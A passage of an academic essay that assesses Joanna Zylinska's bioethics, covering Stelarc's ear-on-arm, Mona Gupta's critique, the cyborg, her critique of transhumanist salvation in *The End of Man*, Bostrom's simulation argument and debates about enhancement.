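Other accounts make the ear sound more alive and more useful than this. Ars Electronica's *Ear on Arm* (2010), from the festival that awarded the work its Golden Nica prize, describes implanted tissue and cartilage with a microphone and transmitter. Prospect's *evolving art* also says the ear is cartilage, and Brunel University calls it "cell-grown". In Stelarc's account, he plans to add cartilage and a lobe grown from his stem cells at a later stage. The mistake may come from a separate 2003 work, for which the artists Oron Catts and Ionat Zurr grew a quarter-size copy of his left ear from living tissue. Guinness World Records' *Are you ear-ing this?* (2026) says the ear can hear, but reports further down that the microphone came out and that Stelarc still plans to replace it.

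### Consent, human nature and hospitality

Stelarc wanted this operation for ten years, so few patients can have consented more thoroughly. Anyone who relies on informed consent will allow him the ear. His consent does not oblige a surgeon to operate, however, and The Week's *Stelarc* notes that some surgeons questioned the operation "given the absence of clinical need". But cosmetic surgeons often operate without clinical need, so those who object to the ear for that reason should also object to much other cosmetic surgery.

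Stelarc intends the microphone in the ear to let someone in Venice listen to whatever it picks up in Melbourne, and The Week reports that it will have no off switch. It will broadcast anyone who talks to him, even over dinner. He cannot consent for them, so on this view he may have the ear but may not broadcast permanently unless the people around him agree.

Respect for human nature leads to a less definite answer. Habermas would have little objection, since Stelarc is an adult who altered his own arm and will pass nothing on to his children. Sandel would object more, because Stelarc openly expresses a drive to mastery when he writes of "a desire to deconstruct our evolutionary architecture" and of engineering extra organs for the media age. In 2012, surgeons at Johns Hopkins built an ear on the arm of Sherrie Walter, who had cancer, in an operation that Brunel University cites as a descendant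 of Stelarc's. A defender of human nature would still want to allow that operation, because it replaced an ear rather than adding an extra one.

Stelarc readily accepts this distinction. Ars Electronica quotes him as saying he sees a prosthesis not as "a sign of lack but rather as a symptom of excess". Zylinska has more difficulty with it. For Stiegler, humans start out lacking something and use tools to make up for it, whereas Stelarc's remark suggests a body that already had enough and was added to anyway. On this point Stelarc is closer to Zylinska's opponents. They can disapprove of his motive, but that isn't a sufficient reason to stop him.

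Zylinska declines to judge Stelarc's ear. In *Of Swans and Ugly Ducklings* she wrote that her ethics would not decide in advance whether correcting a bumpy nose is easier to justify than "a boob job or an ear on one's arm". She would instead examine the "complex relations of power, economy, and ideology" in which people make such choices. That approach is useful here because, according to Brunel University, Discovery Channel US put £180,000 into a documentary about the ear. Television companies therefore had a financial stake in the story of Stelarc's surgery, as they did in *The Swan*.

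The obvious reason to call the women's case discipline and Stelarc's an opening to the unknown is that the women were made to fit a standard and he was not. I find nothing wrong with that reason, but it ranks eccentricity above conformity, and a host who accepts whatever arrives has no such ranking.

Hospitality is also hard to apply when the guests have competing claims. ScienceAlert quotes Stelarc as saying, "This ear is not for me." He means it for distant strangers, which makes it one of his more hospitable works. Yet the more freely he lets them listen, the more he exposes the people in the room with him. Prospect mentions someone else with a claim on him, a patient who was born without an ear, had begun surgery to construct one, and called his "offensive". Levinas recognized this difficulty and held that once a third person appears, I have to compare what I owe to each, which calls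 for justice, laws and institutions. For the ear, this leads back to something like the ordinary bioethics Zylinska started from.

### Gupta's objections and Zylinska's answer

Mona Gupta, a psychiatrist in Toronto, made the most damaging criticism of the theory in her 2010 review. She argued that if we are "already indebted to the other", then we ought to honour the debt, and that this obligation is a norm even if nobody can say beforehand what honouring it involves. She accepted that Zylinska's ethics is non-prescriptive, since it contains no specific rules, but not that it is non-normative.

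A defender could reply, following Svenaeus in *bioética fenomenológica*, that approaches like Levinas's are "proto-ethical", meaning that they explain what the good and the just mean in the first place and leave rules for action to others. This reply suits Levinas's description of the face, but it suits Zylinska less well because she also judges television shows and criticizes some bioart. In *On Life, Movement and Stoppage*, Zylinska (2015) again offers a "non-normative ethics", and in the same sentence she speaks of the human's "expanded obligations" to the Earth. Gupta's term, "non-prescriptive", fits both works better.

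Gupta also thought Zylinska's picture of bioethics was unfair. In her experience, academic bioethics in North America included many theories and clinical bioethics respected ambiguity, so she wondered whether Zylinska had generalised from Britain. Vaage's account partly supports her. According to Vaage, applied bioethicists mostly work case by case, and in institutions they rarely argue from universal duties. But Vaage adds that they most often argue from consequences, and Zylinska's complaint covers anyone who starts from an agreed principle, including the principle that total happiness is what counts. Gupta accepted the criticism that bioethics is human-centred, even for the best work in the field.

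She finished the book with a clearer idea of how Zylinska reframes bioethical debates, but her last doubt was whether this reframing would advance them in practice. Zylinska seemed to her more interested in what life is than in what anyone should do, and seemed to be offering an alternative to bioethics altogether.

Zylinska says in the book that she does not reject the existing tradition. This answers the suspicion that she wanted to replace bioethics, but it does not show that she described the field fairly. It also makes the practical doubt more pressing, because if consent forms and committees are to stay, readers need to know what a committee should do differently after reading her. Gupta asked for this kind of guidance, through a direct comparison with the dominant approaches on particular cases. Zylinska could have offered such a comparison for Stelarc's ear. A committee that followed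 her would ask about the television money and who gets to listen, and it would still need the older principles to decide whether to let the surgeons go ahead.

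## From the cyborg to the critique of technological salvation

Two years after Gupta's review, Zylinska admitted to doubts about the cyborg in a footnote to "Bioethics Otherwise", an essay first published in 2012 in the collection *Telemorphosis*. She now thought the figure's power had become "somewhat exhausted", partly because academic fashion had changed. She also feared that the word was helping theorists who describe humans and machines as parts of a single flow, in which separate beings disappear. In the essay, she tried to return to the human "after the cyborg".

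Most of it is about animals. The philosopher Matthew Calarco had written that people can no longer maintain the distinction between humans and animals, and should not. Zylinska answered that only humans make such proposals, so Calarco relied on the difference he wanted to give up. Her reply is clever but proves little, since the ability to write philosophy might separate us from dogs without giving us any greater moral claim. Her remarks on training are more persuasive. Haraway had described preparing her dog Cayenne for agility competitions, and the philosopher Paul Patton had defended the training of horses as a civil relation between unequals. Zylinska asked why a person would want to master another creature. She thought the argument that training ennobles an animal was too close to colonial stories about improving the native.

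She did not apply this to human enhancement, but a reader of Harris could. Someone who improves another being also chooses what counts as an improvement. Zylinska can object to that only if the two beings are distinct, because a flow of matter contains nobody who could be wronged. Levinas's ethics of the other also depends on this separation, so she had to limit the cyborg to keep her ethics.

The withdrawal was only partial. In the same essay she repeated Stiegler's claim that humans have depended on tools from the start. In The Believer's *Eco-Thoughts*, an interview from about 2019, she borrowed Haraway's line that she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess. Asked about Haraway in *We Have Always Been Artificially Intelligent* (Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann, 2021), she replied that the cyborg can be a critical tool for asking who produces a technology but cannot use it. She again rejected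 the idea of "one big flow of matter and energy".

### Project Man 2.0

By 2018 the cyborg seemed to belong to Zylinska's opponents. In *The End of Man: A Feminist Counterapocalypse*, she starts from the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human influence on the Earth has become irreversible. People often describe it as an apocalypse that ends with human extinction, and she noticed that many of them also promise a rescue. In the Book of Revelation, the sun turns black and the stars fall, and then a New Jerusalem arrives. In the modern version, technology either upgrades humans into gods, which Zylinska calls "Project Man 2.0", or takes them to another planet.

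Her first example is Mark Lynas, a journalist who used to destroy genetically modified crops as an environmental activist. In *The God Species* (2011) he argued that humans should deliberately manage the planet using science. Zylinska mostly accepts this, but she objects that he wanted to do it without limiting economic growth or questioning capitalism. She also dislikes his opening, which retells an experiment by the entrepreneur Craig Venter in the language of Genesis, with Man saying "Let there be life". In 2010 Venter's team had made a bacterial genome from a computer design, but they had to put it into an existing cell whose DNA they had removed. This correction is a good one, and it fits what she had long argued about tools, because even Venter's team depended on something that already existed.

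Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Homo Deus* (2016), reported that inventors and investors had begun to treat death as a "technical glitch". With famine, plague and war under some control in rich regions, he concluded that immortality had replaced equality as the goal. Zylinska admits that he is mostly neutral and occasionally ironic about these plans, but complains that he still tells the story of one self-contained hero, "the human", who will merge with machines and otherwise carry on much as before. She calls this hero a "solipsistic Robocop", after the cyborg policeman of the films. The criticism is hard on Harari, since he can describe an ambition without sharing it. He also attributes human success to cooperation, which doesn't fit the charge of solipsism.

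Zylinska writes that Silicon Valley had taken a renewed interest in 1980s cyborg discourses, which were returning as human enhancement research, gerontology and, with some changes, AI. This is loose as history, because some of these ideas predate the 1980s. Clynes and Kline were redesigning astronauts in 1960, and Pilsch (2017), in *Transhumanism*, finds early statements of transhumanism in books such as Robert Ettinger's *Man into Superman* (1972). Zylinska's remark better describes how the cyborg itself had changed. Haraway had taken it from the space programme and made it a mixed, dependent creature, but the cyborg Zylinska saw returning was much closer to the astronaut.

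Zylinska also mocks the idea that the "fleshy model" of the human is becoming obsolete. Stelarc had said almost the same thing for decades, and in 2002 she treated his work as a kind of hospitality. She does not discuss his slogan in the 2018 book, though she thanks him for commenting on a draft. She could fairly say that the technologists she was criticising had investors who expected a longer life, whereas Stelarc's performances never promised anyone that.

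Some people hope to leave Earth if upgrading humans fails, and Zylinska treats Elon Musk's 2016 plan for a colony of a million people on Mars as another promise of escape. She adds that populist politicians who build walls and promise to restore lost greatness offer white Christian men a similar rescue at home.

### Bostrom and the medium of life

The book's most philosophical passage is about Bostrom's simulation argument. In 2003 he argued that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity is very likely to go extinct before reaching a posthuman stage, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The argument assumes what he called substrate-independence, which Zylinska describes as the conviction that life is a set of computational processes that can run in any medium. She replies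 that life is a process across a whole organism, or even a cluster of organisms, and that nobody can move it unchanged from one body to another. She compares this transferable "life" to the Christian soul.

Bostrom's assumption, however, was about minds. He supposed that a computer with the right structure could be conscious whatever it was made of, and many philosophers of mind agree. Pilsch connects the claim about life with the mathematician John von Neumann, who is often credited with saying that life is a process separable from any particular medium.

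Zylinska allows that life might one day exist without carbon and that different media can carry out complex computation, but she denies that the same life can move from one medium to another. This is a serious objection to mind uploading. It hardly affects the simulation argument, because the simulated people would have been in the computer all along. Their simulated world could also include bodies and surroundings, so they need not be the disembodied minds she objects to.

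She also argued that the hypothesis appealed to Musk and to Sam Altman, whom she described at the time as a venture capitalist and a chairman of OpenAI, because it promised the rich and powerful that things would change while they stayed in charge. Perhaps it did, but that would not make the hypothesis wrong.

### The feminist counterapocalypse

Zylinska takes the name of her alternative from the theologian Catherine Keller, who wrote that a counter-apocalypse recognises itself as a kind of apocalypse and then tries to interrupt the habit. The title is therefore partly a joke. Zylinska wants people to give up the idea of a self-sufficient White Christian Man who stands for everyone, but she does not want men to disappear. She says the gender of the storytellers troubles her less than the kind of story they tell, in which a wounded hero rises above the mess he has made.

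She replaces this hero with precarity, which the anthropologist Anna Lowenhaupt Tsing defines as "life without the promise of stability". Tsing followed the trade in matsutake, a mushroom prized in Japan and gathered in the forests of Oregon. The pickers include immigrants from South East Asia and white Americans who have left regular employment. Tsing regards their insecurity as the normal condition of our time. She also argues that every species survives by collaborating with others, and that collaboration changes, or "contaminates", everyone involved.

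Zylinska combines this with the work of Judith Butler, a philosopher who developed Levinas's ethics. For Butler, the vulnerable life of another person makes a demand on me, even if that person is a supposed enemy. Butler also stresses that political circumstances expose some people to far more danger than others.

The result is an attitude more than a programme. People would stop waiting for rescue, admit how much they depend on other people and other species, and aim for what Tsing calls "good-enough" worlds, which always need revising. In *The End of Man, One More Time*, a 2018 post on her publisher's blog, Zylinska adds that a feminist counterapocalypse would contest many technical solutions without being anti-technological. But she gives no way of telling which solutions to contest. A vaccine and a longevity drug both make a body less vulnerable, and accepting precarity gives no reason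 to take the first and refuse the second. Butler's point about unequal danger is more helpful because it suggests putting the most exposed people first. Harris could accept that too, since he wanted a fairer world as well as a smarter one.

### What she kept from the early books

Zylinska never cites *The Cyborg Experiments* in *The End of Man*. She cites the first 63 pages of *Bioethics in the Age of New Media* in a single note, to support the claim that Levinas challenges the self-sufficient subject of moral theory. When she contrasts critical posthumanism with Bostrom's version, a reader might expect her to cite her early books, but she cites Haraway, Hayles, Herbrechter and others. She presents *The End of Man* as both a follow-up and an alternative to another of her books, *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* (2014).

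Much of the substance is still familiar. Zylinska still holds that others are part of the self before it meets them, and she still takes her account of obligation from Levinas. Her ethics is still non-normative and does not prescribe what people should do, so Gupta's objection applies to this book too. In "Bioethics Otherwise", she had even refused to let a single "example" represent her bioethics, because people would then measure other cases against it. That makes the practical comparison Gupta wanted even harder, although Zylinska added that she had discussed many cases elsewhere.

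Zylinska's discussion of Stephen Hawking comes closest to the old argument about prosthesis. She draws on a study by Hélène Mialet, who described how the physicist worked through a computer, a speech synthesiser, assistants and nurses while the public admired him as a pure mind. Mialet treated him as an extreme case of a common dependence, since other great men of science also relied on wives, secretaries, cleaners and instruments that their admirers overlooked. Zylinska could have found all this in Mialet, Haraway and Butler, so the likeness to her early books does not prove that she was reworking them.

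The setting of climate change and apocalypse is new to her argument. Gender and money already mattered in her chapter on *The Swan*, which was about women whom surgeons altered to fit a standard. In 2018 she wrote about men who wanted to alter humanity and the investors who paid for it. Her opponents on enhancement had also changed, from Harris and Habermas in 2010 to mostly a journalist, a popular historian and some entrepreneurs. She attacks the enhancement movement without returning to its best arguments. Bostrom is the only leading transhumanist in her bibliography, and she cites his simulation paper, not his work on enhancement.

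Hoyle (2024), in the sociology doctoral thesis *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, identifies what Zylinska describes as transhumanism and takes the point about gender further. Hoyle argues that transhumanists reproduce the privileges of white, able-bodied men even when they imagine a future beyond gender. She also warns about a different attack on transhumanism, from some feminists who oppose transgender rights and treat gender transition and transhumanism as parts of one conspiracy that threatens the sexed body. Originary technicity lets Zylinska criticise the promise of transcendence without defending a natural body.

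### Is transhumanism a religion?

The historian David Noble connected technology with salvation before Zylinska did. His *The Religion of Technology* (1997) traced the hope of being saved by technology back to the Middle Ages. The novelist Charles Stross called one transhumanist prediction "The Rapture of the Nerds". The Nation's podcast episode *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (2024) compares transhumanism with the Christian resurrection, though it notes that many transhumanists are firm atheists. Gómez-Marín argues in *The false religion of transhumanism* that transhumanism is a religion disguised as a technological programme.

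Most transhumanists are firmly secular. Pilsch reports that Max More, a philosopher whose definition of transhumanism became standard within the movement, called religion "entropic". But More also hoped that transhumanism would replace religions with other systems that give life meaning, and Pilsch calls this "something of a bait and switch". More and another transhumanist, Martine Rothblatt, have answered academics who called the movement utopian. Rothblatt compared transhumanists to the nineteenth-century pioneers who fought for universal education, railways and public health. More said that transhumanists want "perpetual progress" and no final perfect state. He was not discussing religion there, but the goal he described differs from the New Jerusalem.

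A story can sound religious and still contain technical claims that are true. Noble mostly used metaphors, such as a rocket that recalls a saint flying up to heaven, but the life-extension researcher Aubrey de Grey means his claims literally. Pilsch reports that in 2005 de Grey said people might stay between the biological ages of 20 and 25 indefinitely, and suggested that the technology for thousand-year lives could be less than 25 years away. Biological evidence will show by around 2030 whether that prediction was right.

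Zylinska could reply that she never set out to refute de Grey. She mainly wants to know what the story of salvation hides, especially who bears the burdens of the future and who gets left out of it. Those are good questions, but anyone can ask them without mentioning religion. By Keller's definition, Zylinska also borrows the apocalyptic form, so if that form were enough to discredit a view, it would discredit hers too.

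Another reason Pilsch objects when academics dismiss transhumanism is that he thinks it is the only current way of imagining a future as alien to us as the classless society was in the late nineteenth century. He still accepts much of the criticism, including the charge that transhumanism has become entangled with consumer capitalism. His argument draws on Fredric Jameson, a Marxist critic who treated Utopia as a way of thinking beyond capitalism. Zylinska uses Jameson too, for the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. She is probably right about the companies she discusses, since a future in which investors sell immortality is not very alien. Pilsch's case rests on older and stranger material, such as modernist art and early science fiction.

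### Ordinary enhancements

Pilsch also discusses the bioethicist Nicholas Agar, who separates acceptable enhancement from radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. Spectators can identify with the sprinter Usain Bolt but not with the Flash, a comic-book hero who runs fast enough to travel in time. Nearly all of Zylinska's examples are of the radical kind. Her charge that enhancement promises salvation doesn't apply to a pill that slightly improves memory or a drug that delays dementia, yet she directs it at human enhancement research and gerontology without separating modest projects from grand ones.

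Zylinska cannot draw the line where Agar does, because he measures an enhancement against what we now recognise as human, and she denies that the human provides a fixed measure. She instead judges a technology by the promises people make about it. This is awkward, because a company could escape her criticism by selling the same drug without promising immortality.

Her argument about the relational self applies to ordinary enhancements, but it doesn't support a general judgment for or against them. She told Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann that people who recognise their entanglement with technologies must ask what particular technologies do, and a bioethicist who judges enhancements case by case would agree. Policing and education, for example, are both technologies in her sense, and the police treat different people very differently.

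Zylinska (2026) returned to death and ageing in *Interview with Benedetta Milani*, where she said that "tech bros" treat death as a problem they can solve with more data, computing power and capital, and that they are trying "to save themselves alone". She regards ageing as a part of life that brings loss and perhaps some wisdom, though she warns feminists not to romanticise it. The charge of selfishness fits a billionaire who buys treatments for himself, but not a researcher who wants to spare strangers from dementia or someone who would like a few more years with a parent.

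Ettinger was baffled by people who would not concede that living is better than dying. Zylinska does not dispute that living is better, but she objects to the fantasy of a sealed body that needs nobody. A much longer life would not provide such a body. A woman of 150 could still fall ill or lose a friend, and she would depend on other people and on machines for longer than anyone does now.
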